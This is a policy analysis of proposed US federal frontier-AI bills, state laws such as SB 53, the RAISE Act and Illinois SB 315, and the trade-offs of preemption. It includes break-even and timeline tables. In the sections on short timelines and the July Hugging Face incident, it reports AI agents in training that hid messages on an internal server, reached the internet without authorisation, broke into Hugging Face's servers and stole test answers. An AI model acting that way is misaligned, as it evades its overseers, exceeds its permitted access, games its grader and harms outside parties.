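The July bill gives the department 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, auditor licenses, and which changes to a model or framework count as major. It sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Under general administrative law, someone harmed by the delay could ask a court to order the department to finish the rules, but that would also take time, and the court would not dictate their content.

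Congress set a discouraging precedent with a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Khan notes that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. AI incidents will probably be harder to define, because there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The July bill requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model but doesn't define "loss of control".

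Khan's warning about the timing of preemption in OpenAI's plan also applies to both House texts. Congress can preempt state laws with a single sentence, but evaluation methods and a profession of qualified auditors take years to develop.

Delay would also suit some developers. If the department never licensed an auditor under the July bill, the largest companies would never face adequacy audits, and states could not require their own. The department may grant a license only if every part of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. An official who wanted no audits could legally block them by finding fault with every plan.

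### An unwilling commerce secretary

The commerce secretary, or people the secretary picks, would make most of these decisions. The July bill lets the secretary appoint the under secretary who runs the system. The secretary must consult that person before issuing an emergency order but may ignore the advice. The department could also raise the thresholds that decide which companies the rules cover. It must keep covering developers whose activities pose a catastrophic risk, but a secretary who thinks few developers pose such a risk could exempt many companies.

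The current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gives advocates reason to worry. He has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and as of July, Bullock saw no public sign that Lutnick had changed his mind, although other cabinet members had. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered Lutnick's department to draw up a list of onerous state AI laws.

Advocates should not judge a permanent law by one secretary, though, because Lutnick's successor might use the same powers vigorously. The worry is stronger for the June draft, because a secretary who stalled until Trump's term ends in January 2029 would have used up most of its three years.

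### Weak enforcement and skeptical courts

Suppose the department licenses good auditors, and one of them finds a company's safeguards inadequate. Both texts then require the company to describe what it is doing in response. They set fines for refusing to hire an auditor or denying access to records, but not for leaving the problem unfixed. The July bill lets the secretary intervene if the danger amounts to an imminent catastrophic risk. Below that level, the company can explain that it disagrees with the auditor and continue as before.

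CAISI might try to close this gap with a rule that made an auditor's recommendations binding. Bullock thinks such a rule would be vulnerable in court, because judges have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute allows instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. Bullock therefore wants Congress to write the penalty into the statute.

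The risk is smaller where Congress is specific. The July bill orders the department to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company would struggle to argue that the department lacked authority to set any. The company could still challenge a particular requirement, and if a court suspended the rule during the case, state law would remain preempted.

The June draft also has a little-noticed confidentiality clause. If a company gives CAISI information in the course of CAISI's duties, the clause forbids any government to use that information to regulate the activity it describes. Those duties include reviewing audit reports, so a company might argue that officials could not act on what an audit revealed. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat much of the draft's purpose, but Congress should not leave the question open. The July bill has no such clause.

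Both texts also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor would have little to fear except losing its license. Under the July bill, an auditor can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, but not if it had reported the weakness and the company ignored its advice. This gives auditors a reason to be candid, provided that the department is willing to revoke licenses.

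### Why Bullock and Leicht would take the risk

Bullock acknowledges most of these problems but still wants the federal system, because he thinks only federal agencies can build the expertise that serious AI regulation will need. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing and administering technical rules. New York's financial regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, but Bullock thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep it from supervising California software companies as closely.

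Bullock also thinks legal powers are worth having before anyone wants to use them. The Mythos model changed minds in the administration within weeks, and another shock could do the same. If Congress had already passed a statute, officials who suddenly wanted to act would have a procedure, a staff and a legal basis. Without one, Bullock expects them to improvise again, as they did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5. Anton Leicht made a similar point in a July comment that Trahan published, saying he valued outside evaluations partly because they would quickly build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles".

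Bullock's argument is a strong one for a federal law but a much weaker one for preemption. An agency can hire engineers and license auditors while California keeps enforcing SB 53. Trahan's November revision, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would build federal capacity while leaving stronger state laws in force. The argument supports giving up state powers only when combined with a prediction that Congress won't pass a federal law without preemption.

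The argument is also hard to reconcile with the June draft, which would close the agency after three years. That is a bad time to close it if its main benefit is expertise that takes years to build. Congress could instead keep the agency and let the limits on the states expire. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal was similar in that it would have ended its limits on the states while keeping its disclosure duties.

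Unused federal powers are also worth less if the states have lost theirs. Suppose a commerce secretary ignores the law for three years, then starts to enforce it after a frightening incident. The statute would have proved useful, as Bullock predicts, but preemption would have kept the states from acting during those three years, and advocates have to count that as a drawback.

### Would the safeguards catch a failure?

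**State attorneys general** could sue developers under either House text, which should help if the US Justice Department lost interest in enforcing the law. But they must first opt in under federal regulations, and the Commerce Department may choose not to write any. A state could argue that it has the right to opt in anyway, but the company it sued would dispute that. The sponsors could fix this by letting an attorney general opt in by letter.

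State attorneys general can enforce federal requirements, but they cannot write requirements or license auditors if the department fails to. If the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the state's case stops. It resumes if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution. A lenient federal settlement might count as a binding resolution and end the state's case for good.

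The July bill also gives states a smaller role in emergencies. The June draft required an auditor that found a violation posing an imminent catastrophic risk to alert every participating attorney general within seven days. The July bill instead requires an auditor that sees an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, which is faster but relies on one official to respond.

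A sunset clause limits how long a failure can last. If the department had done nothing by the third year, the June draft's preemption would have lapsed and states could have resumed enforcement. However, each part of the draft has its own end date, so Congress could have renewed the preemption and let the audits expire, as an industry tired of audits would ask it to do. No law can stop a later Congress from doing this, but the draft could have made the preemption end automatically whenever the federal audits did.

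In the comment that Trahan published, AVERI asked the sponsors to ensure that "state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". Under that condition, California, New York and Illinois would keep enforcing their own laws if officials never finished the federal rules.

AVERI's condition would also change developers' incentives. A company that dislikes oversight gains from every month of delay under the July bill, but the condition would keep it subject to state law until the federal system was running. Its lobbyists would then have a reason to press Congress for money and the department for rules.

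The sponsors would still have to define "ready". If the commerce secretary decides, a secretary who wants to get rid of state law could declare an empty system ready. A test based on facts anyone can check would be safer. For example, the statute could keep the Illinois audit in force until the department had published final licensing rules and licensed enough auditors to cover every very large developer. SB 53's incident reports could end earlier, once the federal reporting system was open.

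The July bill includes a requirement that could help with such a test. Every year, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, must report on how many licensed auditors exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The bill attaches no consequences to a bad report, but Congress could change it so that preemption takes effect only after a good one.

### An illustration of the break-even point

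The value of a deal depends on how likely the federal system is to work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the state powers that advocates give up are worth 1 unit of safety, a federal system that works is worth 3, and one that fails is worth nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, the deal is worth 3*p* on average, so it is better than keeping the state powers only if *p* is greater than one third.

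With AVERI's condition, states keep their powers if the federal system fails before it is ready. Assuming every failure happens that early, the deal is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is more than 1 whenever there is any chance of success.

| Chance that the federal system works | Value of the deal | Value with AVERI's condition |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 33⅓% | 1.0 | 1.67 |
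| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Someone who thinks the federal government has a 20 percent chance of carrying out its side should reject the deal without AVERI's condition but accept it with the condition. The condition adds little for someone who puts the chance at 80 percent, which may be why optimists treat the timing as a minor issue.

But a federal system can also start well and collapse later, for instance if Congress cuts its budget. AVERI's condition doesn't help then, because the state laws are already gone. The one-third threshold now applies to the chance that the system will keep working once it has started. If that chance were only 25 percent, the federal system would be worth 0.75 on the day it replaced the state laws, and the trade would lose value even with the condition. To cover this risk, a bill would need a clause that revived state powers whenever the federal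 system stopped working. Neither House text has one, although the June sunset would have had a similar effect after three years.

The chance of success needed to break even also depends heavily on the assumed values. If a working federal system were worth only 1.5 times as much as the state powers, the plain deal would need a two-thirds chance. If instead a failed system were still worth half as much as the state powers, because developers kept publishing frameworks and model reports, a 20 percent chance would be enough. Bullock's low opinion of state enforcement implies that the state powers are worth little, which makes the deal look better at any given chance of success.

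### The White House Accord as a test

Advocates will soon have some new evidence about whether the federal government can carry out its side. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

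The order of these deadlines repeats, on a small scale, a weakness of the House texts. Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first contracts may leave unclear what an auditor should check. The auditors will also be unlicensed, because no federal licensing system exists.

The Accord is still useful evidence about the administration's willingness to act, which Bullock could only hope for in July. Advocates should look at whether the companies name auditors with no financial stake in the companies, and whether the January standards are specific enough that a company could fail them. A vague list of good practices could meet the deadline, but it would be a bad sign for the minimum requirements that the July bill leaves to the Commerce Department.

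Advocates would learn more from a missed deadline than from a met one, because these deadlines should be easy to meet. The president has signed the Accord, the companies have agreed to it, and voluntary standards do not have to go through formal rulemaking or survive a lawsuit. An administration that missed a deadline under these conditions would probably struggle to write and defend three sets of binding rules in 180 days. Meeting both deadlines would be encouraging, but it would not show that officials can make an unwilling company comply.

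## Do short AI timelines favor a deal or count against it?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. He therefore wants federal officials to start learning to regulate AI now. But he also thinks Congress should not stop states from passing new laws in the years when people may need them most, and it is hard to write one bill that meets both aims.

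Many safety advocates have short timelines, meaning they expect AI able to cause or prevent a catastrophe within a few years. Short timelines make a federal law more urgent, but they also make each year of lost state power more harmful, so advocates with the same timelines can disagree about the deal.

### Why short timelines favor settling now

Governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) warn that if officials wait until the danger is obvious, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". If the early end of Bullock's range is right, that window closes around the middle of 2028.

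Leicht argued in 2025 against waiting for the next Congress, measuring the delay in generations of AI models. If developers release several generations while advocates wait, a modest law now could do more good than a strong one later. In *The Night Before Preemption*, he added that stalling can block the other side's plans but is a poor way to pass one's own. He thought safety advocates might do better to take a "pyrrhic victory" than an adjournment.

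There is also a technical reason to hurry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, observes that today's misaligned models misbehave openly. Developers can train only against misbehavior they detect, which tends to leave the kind that is harder to see. Incident reports from 2027 might therefore reveal more than reports from 2029. SB 53 already collects some of this evidence, but the federal bills would collect more.

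These are good reasons to want federal law and federal expertise soon, but Congress might supply some of the expertise without preemption. The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a separate Obernolte bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year for five years, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, also from the Canary Institute. But that bill gives CAISI no regulatory powers, so officials would learn to evaluate models but wouldn't get the regulatory practice Bullock wants them to have.

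### Why short timelines favor refusing

Bullock worried less about the existing laws the June draft would override than about the laws it would keep states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He expects that as the risks become harder to deny, states will enact laws that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. If dangerous systems arrive in those years, a three-year preemption of state laws could cover the whole period in which the rules matter.

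Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who accepted preemption in principle, used a similar argument against the ten-year moratorium in 2025. He predicted that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and said that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that even three years is too long, because many legislatures working in parallel will find good rules faster than a single regulator.

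Short timelines also make disclosure look weak. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken out of a capabilities test run without the usual guardrails. They crossed the company's network to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* concludes that the June draft would have required OpenAI to send CAISI a confidential report within 15 days. OpenAI could have kept using both models, and it voluntarily told the public more than the draft would have required.

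Some advocates think no disclosure law is adequate. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that governments should prohibit superintelligence because they believe it could cause human extinction. Anyone who agrees with them and expects superintelligence soon will think that safety frameworks written by developers are not worth giving up any state power.

The sponsors of the state laws are also unsure that legislation can keep up with AI. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) predicted that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. The five lawmakers, from California, New York and Illinois, asked developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, which third parties could verify. They said this should not replace state, federal or international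 action. But if AI does outpace governments, both a federal deal and the state laws it would displace may matter less than any agreement among the companies.

### How soon do the participants expect dangerous AI?

People in this debate use dates loosely, and they are often talking about different events.

| Who | What might arrive | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | AI that changes the world fundamentally | Possibly within 2 years | Personal prediction |
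| Winter and Bullock, April 2026 | A transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution | "Real possibility" within 10 years | Assumption they don't try to prove |
| Bullock, July 2026, on the June draft | Extremely serious national security implications | Possibly within 2 years, or at some point within 10 | Judgment, with no probability attached |
| Bullock, July 2026, in AI Frontiers | Transformative AI | Some possibility within about 15 years | Assumption for planning |
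| Dean Ball | General superintelligence | 80–90% likely within 20 years | Personal probability |

The timelines range from two years to twenty. None comes from a survey or a statistical model, and only Ball, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, gives a probability for his. The range partly reflects different definitions, since a model could help someone build a weapon long before anyone would call it superintelligent.

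Bullock's three entries are consistent because he is describing how far ahead governments should plan, not when he expects the technology to arrive. Bullock (2026) argues for building expertise even if transformative AI is 15 years away, so his argument for capacity holds across a wide range of dates. The case for giving up state power in return for that capacity depends much more on timing.

### A calendar example

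Suppose a federal law takes effect in January 2027 and bars states from regulating model development until January 2030. The new agency needs 18 months to get up and running, so it starts real work in July 2028. The table compares three arrival dates for dangerous systems, with the first and last near the ends of Bullock's range.

| Dangerous systems arrive | With the deal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
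| January 2028 | States are barred from acting, and the agency is six months from working | Three state laws are in force, Illinois's audits are starting, and states may have passed stricter laws in 2027 |
| January 2031 | States have been free for a year; the agency has 2½ years of practice if Congress renewed it | States have had four more years to legislate; federal officials may still be improvising |
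| January 2036 | The limits on states ended six years ago; what matters is which rules and institutions the deal left behind | Congress and the states have had nine years to act |

The deal looks worst in the first row. But if the systems arrived in December 2028 instead, the agency would have been operating for five months and might be more useful than the blocked state laws. For someone with short timelines, a difference of a few months can therefore change whether the deal seems worth accepting.

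The second row depends on renewal, because under the June draft the federal rules would expire along with the limits on the states. An agency that Congress did not renew would close after 18 months of real work. The draft also authorizes money for CAISI only for fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Fiscal 2029 ends in September, so in this example the authorized money would run out three months before the states got their powers back.

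The July House bill would change the table in two ways. Its limits on the states are narrower but permanent, so they would still apply in 2031 and 2036. It also lets the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model without waiting for the new rules, after consulting the under secretary for AI security. This power could be available in January 2028 if the secretary had appointed that official by then. An advocate with short timelines therefore has more reason to accept the July bill than the June draft, even though the July bill's preemption is permanent.

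Short timelines are a problem for federal rules beyond transparency, because the rules that would improve most on state law take longest to build. In her analysis of OpenAI's federal plan, Khan calls transparency the easiest part to start, since Congress could copy SB 53 and the frameworks developers already publish. Her analysis also shows that a deadline could defeat the plan's stronger requirement that CAISI evaluate each model before release, because the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time.

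### Does disclosure lead to binding rules or replace them?

For many advocates, the decision depends on what they expect to follow a disclosure law. Three years without new state laws may be worth accepting if audits and incident reports persuade Congress to pass binding safety rules. But if Congress treats disclosure as sufficient, the states will have given up their chance to act in exchange for a law that can't block a model's release.

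This belief interacts with timing. Suppose, as in the earlier break-even example, that the state powers are worth 1 and a working federal system is worth 3. Suppose also that the agency does start working in July 2028. The deal then loses 1 if dangerous systems arrive before that month and gains 2 if they arrive between then and January 2030. If they arrive later, assume the deal gains 1 if disclosure has led to binding rules and loses 1 if disclosure has replaced them.

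| Chance of arrival before July 2028 / by January 2030 / later | Net value if disclosure leads to binding rules | Net value if it replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 5% / 10% / 85% | +1.00 | −0.70 |

Someone in the first row should refuse the deal, whatever they think about disclosure, because the systems will probably arrive before the agency is ready. An emergency power that worked from the first day could reverse that conclusion. If it were worth 1.5 during those 18 months, the deal would be worth about 0.7 even in the first row. In the other two rows, the answer depends on the expected effect of disclosure, which matters most to people with long timelines.

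The states' record suggests that disclosure requirements can lead to stronger rules. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and Illinois added audits ten months later. But Illinois was free to go further than California. Under a federal ceiling, only Congress could strengthen the rules on the subjects the ceiling covered.

Congress moves slowly, and Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They expected that broad preemption would last once enacted and that Congress would not pass a substantial AI law soon afterward. They were writing about a moratorium that offered nothing in return, but Bullock also worried that the June draft might lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely".

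The three-year sunset is the best answer to this. If Congress did nothing, both halves of the June deal would lapse, so either side could force new talks by refusing to renew it. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* expects those talks to draw on three years of audit reports and incident data. There would be closer to two years of audits, but even that would be much better evidence than Congress has now.

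The evidence is also more likely to produce binding rules if the public can see it, because confidential incident reports might persuade officials without putting pressure on legislators. The July bill is better here, since it would require large developers to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each yearly compliance audit. But it has no sunset to prompt Congress to revisit the subject.

### If dangerous systems are decades away

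An advocate with long timelines can wait a year for better wording and should worry more about terms that will be hard to undo. Ball expects superintelligence within 20 years but warns that early regulation creates path dependency, so a bad first choice can shape everything that follows. He applies this mainly to heavy-handed safety rules, but permanent preemption is also an early choice that is hard to reverse.

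The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with some federal steps and then regularly reconsidering what to leave to the states, because AI is new and hard to define. On this view, three years of preemption is much easier to accept than a permanent clause, even a narrow one.

Long timelines also give courts more time to strike down part of a deal. Neither House text makes preemption depend on the federal duties. Industry groups have already argued that state technology laws unconstitutionally force companies to speak. If a court struck down the federal disclosure rules on that ground, the limits on the states would probably survive. Those limits would last at most three years under the June draft, but could last until Congress passed another law under the July bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that one sentence could fix this by voiding either half of the deal if a court struck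 down the other.

The same post offers a reason to want the federal agency in a statute, no matter how distant the danger is. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has lasted about sixty years because Congress wrote it into law. The Cyber Safety Review Board followed the same model but was created by executive order in 2022, and officials dissolved it by memo in January 2025 while it was investigating a major breach of American telephone networks.

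## Who could act fastest after an AI disaster, and would preemption stop the states?

Opponents of preemption often argue that states must stay free to legislate after an AI disaster because Congress will be too slow. A column in Gulf Today (2026) describes states as the country's "first responders" when new products begin to affect people, and the Carnegie Endowment calls them "regulators of first resort" where Congress has lagged. Weinberg points out that Congress has failed to pass a general privacy law since the internet began. Public anger might also last only a few months, so a federal law that blocked state legislation during that time could waste the best chance to pass strict rules.

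States have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not, which supports part of this argument. But the Trump administration took the quickest government action against an AI model in 2026.

### How long a frontier law takes

| Law or bill | Starting point | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Became a frontier bill on July 9, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduced in March 2025 | December 2025; amendment signed in March 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
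| Illinois SB 315 | On the governor's desk by mid-June 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Draft released June 4, 2026 | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | – | Frameworks due at least a year after enactment |

SB 53 shows how fast a state can act. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the frontier provisions on July 9, 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill 82 days later, and companies had to comply less than six months after the announcement.

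But Wiener had a head start, because he was amending a bill that was before the legislature and Newsom's expert group had already made its recommendations. Californians had also spent much of 2024 arguing about SB 1047. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) dates that bill to February 2024, so California took 23 months to go from its first frontier bill to a frontier law in force. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it became law.

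New York is a better guide to what happens when a governor wants changes. The legislature passed the RAISE Act within about three months of its introduction, but Governor Hochul took another six months to sign it, and companies will not have to comply until 22 months after the bill was introduced.

A disaster would speed up lawmaking, but the legislative calendar could still delay it. In 2026, Newsom had to finish signing bills by September 30, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If a disaster happened in October, California normally couldn't pass a law until January unless the governor called a special session.

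### The June order against Fable 5

After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, the White House tried a voluntary approach before taking a much harsher step. It first set up a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of new models before release, Bullock reports.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

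The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The administration blamed the company, and a senior official claimed that Anthropic's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

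No legislature could have moved that fast. Preemption would not have affected the order, because it limits states, not the president. So in the first hours of an emergency, advocates lose little by giving up state power, provided the president wants to act.

That is a big condition. Officials withdrew Fable 5 over what Anthropic described as a narrow flaw. A month later, a different company's models broke into an outside business, and the White House's next big step, ten weeks after that, was a set of voluntary commitments. Kuang reports that in September Trump called demands for an AI slowdown a "conspiracy".

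### The July break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an emergency that built up over two months. In May, AI agents in training runs for unreleased research models began leaving files for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, using it as an improvised message board. On May 26, an agent used the server to reach the internet, which agents were not supposed to be able to access.

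An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity crashed the server on July 4, the managers who handled the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server by July 8, and agents were back on the internet the same day.

Many of these agents were taking a difficult hacking test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 10, one found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online. Over the next two days, the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Most had already found the answers but wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

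On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm, 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access. The company told the public on July 21. It quarantined the main model's weights, delayed some training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

A government cannot respond quickly to an incident it has not heard about, and the state reporting laws did not help with the break-in. At a hearing on August 10, a California emergency official said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the New York and Illinois laws would have covered it, because nobody was hurt and, before an investigation, it is hard to show that a model's deception raised catastrophic risk. Even a mandatory report would have had to include little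 more than a date and a short summary.

The federal texts would have worked better, because their broader definitions cover a loss of control that hurts nobody. Under the July bill's 72-hour deadline, the Commerce Department might have received a report in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have decided that what its internal team saw did not qualify as one.

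The public learned what OpenAI chose to reveal. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only 18 days of activity. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, Mission Local reports.

### Who responded, and when

| Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Who | Response | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | House sponsors | Introduced the FRONTIER Act | No |
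| 20 | California | Held a legislative hearing and announced a cyber defense program | No |
| 59 | Newsom | Ordered agencies to recommend new rules | No |
| 70 | White House | Signed an accord with AI companies | Only voluntarily |
| 120 | California | Published the recommendations | No |
| 121 | Trahan | Summarized a stronger FRONTIER Act | No |

The House sponsors look quickest only because they had released the first draft of their bill seven weeks earlier, after months of negotiation.

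California did the most afterward, but mostly through its executive branch. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. Governor Gavin Newsom announced a program to help agencies and utilities defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks (Governor of California, 2026). In September, he appointed four experts to advise on his AI executive order, including on whether to place independent verifiers inside AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

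States can be slow to build institutions too. Newsom also signed a law on certifying independent AI auditors, but the state's registry of auditors need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

By early December, neither Congress nor California had enacted a rule that would have forced OpenAI to report the break-in, although conditions in California were unusually favorable. Even OpenAI was asking for a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI made the request in late August, when the legislative year was almost over.

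The public pressure has lasted for months so far. Newsom was still responding to it two months after the disclosure, and members of Congress were writing stronger bills at four months. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the meantime, which kept the subject in the news. The press might stop covering a single disaster sooner.

This is only a partial test because nobody died. An attack that killed hundreds of people would put far more pressure on every legislature, and SB 53 would require a report of it.

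The responses that took effect quickly relied on powers officials already had, such as export controls and the attorney general's power to investigate. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, made a similar point when he told Mission Local that security planners prepare their response before an attack. New York has partly done this, since its new AI office will be able to write rules without waiting for the legislature. Advocates who care about speed should ask which officials will already have emergency powers when a disaster happens, as well as which legislature could then pass a law.

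### Can a state manage a national emergency?

Arnold and Llerena say that states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security threats, and they expect the federal government to take the lead. They also criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of what companies report about their internal use of AI. These restrictions could keep a state from passing a warning to the federal officials who need it.

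This is a good argument for federal emergency powers but a weaker one against state legislation, because most of what states would do after a disaster is not emergency management. Illinois, for example, can require an audit without having an intelligence agency. States can also help when the federal government struggles to get answers. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reports, while Bonta was starting his investigation.

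### Would laws written in a panic be any good?

Congress can move fast when frightened. The USA PATRIOT Act became law within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, and people have argued ever since about whether it gave the government too much power to spy on Americans.

AI laws could go wrong in similar ways. Phillips-Robins and Singer recall that SB 1047 would have made cloud computing companies monitor their customers' AI development, which raised fears of surveillance. The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down also led to a debate about open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Legislators had months to hear these objections in 2024, but after a disaster they might pass such a bill in a week.

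However, Congress could panic too, and its mistakes would affect every state. The closest thing to a panicked decision in 2026 was the federal order against Fable 5. California, by contrast, gave its agencies two months to prepare recommendations.

The best protection against a bad emergency law is a good one written beforehand. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July break-in, and Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and stronger precautions. But Newsom vetoed it, so a state can also miss its chance to prepare. Preemption would make that more likely, because state legislators have little reason to draft detailed rules they aren't allowed to pass.

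### Why a ban is hard to repeal

Supporters of a deal can answer that Congress could lift preemption if it turned out badly. Congress has the legal power to do so, but the rules that make preemption hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal.

A repeal bill would first go to a committee in each chamber, and a chair who opposed it could decline to schedule a vote. In the House, 218 members can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but this is slow and rarely works. In the Senate, 41 members can normally block a bill with a filibuster. If a repeal passed both chambers, the president could veto it, and 34 senators or 146 House members could then keep the ban in place by voting against an override.

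Preemption is harder to repeal than to keep out of a bill. The Senate removed the 2025 moratorium from a larger bill by 99 to 1, though a simple majority would have been enough. If the moratorium had already been law, repealing it would have required 60 votes in the Senate, a House majority and Trump's signature. An earlier example of preemption, the 1978 ban on state regulation of air fares, is still in force.

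A terrible disaster could overcome these obstacles, as September 11 did. But Congress might then prefer to write another federal law, and the industry would ask for preemption in that one too.

If Congress lifted the ban, states could immediately enforce any laws still on their books. Stronger laws would have to go through the legislature, which took three to nine months for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

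The ban in the June draft would expire after three years, so the filibuster and the veto would be obstacles to renewing it instead of repealing it. The July bill's ban is permanent, and people who accept it because Congress can always change its mind are relying on a repeal that a committee chair could block.

### What states could still do under each bill

The table assumes that a disaster happens while the federal law is in force.

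| State response | June draft | July bill | Revised FRONTIER Act, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecute crimes or sue under general laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limit how hospitals or utilities use AI | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Require reports when a model escapes during testing | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Require outside audits of catastrophic risk | Mostly blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
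| Require a kill switch | Blocked if developers must build it in before release | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Order a company to withdraw a released model | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, unless it conflicts with federal emergency powers | Probably allowed |
| Halt work on an unreleased model | Blocked | Uncertain | Probably allowed |

The June draft's exemption for deployed models would not clearly have covered an incident like July's, because the model mainly responsible for the break-in was unreleased. To use the exemption, California would have had to persuade a court that internal testing counts as deployment.

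Under the July bill, a state such as California could probably order a company to shut down a dangerous model, but it could not require the incident reports that would show the model was dangerous. It would have to learn of the danger from the Commerce Department, the press or voluntary disclosure by the company.

Under the November revision, states could do nearly everything on the list. A court might still strike down a state order that contradicted a federal one, for example if California told a company to delete a model that the commerce secretary had told it to preserve as evidence.

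Uncertainty about preemption matters more in an emergency. A company that received a state shutdown order could ask a federal judge to suspend it while the court decided whether federal law preempted it. If the judge agreed, the order would not be in force when it was needed, even if the state eventually won.

### Could Congress write an emergency exception?

No exemption in the June draft or the July bill takes effect only after a disaster. Congress could add one, but it would have to make several difficult choices.

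Congress could use the state laws' thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as the trigger for an exception to preemption. This would be easy to understand, but it would let states act only after the catastrophe and would not have covered the July break-in. If any loss of control triggered the exception, it would have applied for much of 2026, and developers would say the preemption was worthless. A middle option is to include any incident in which a model gains unauthorized access to another organization's systems.

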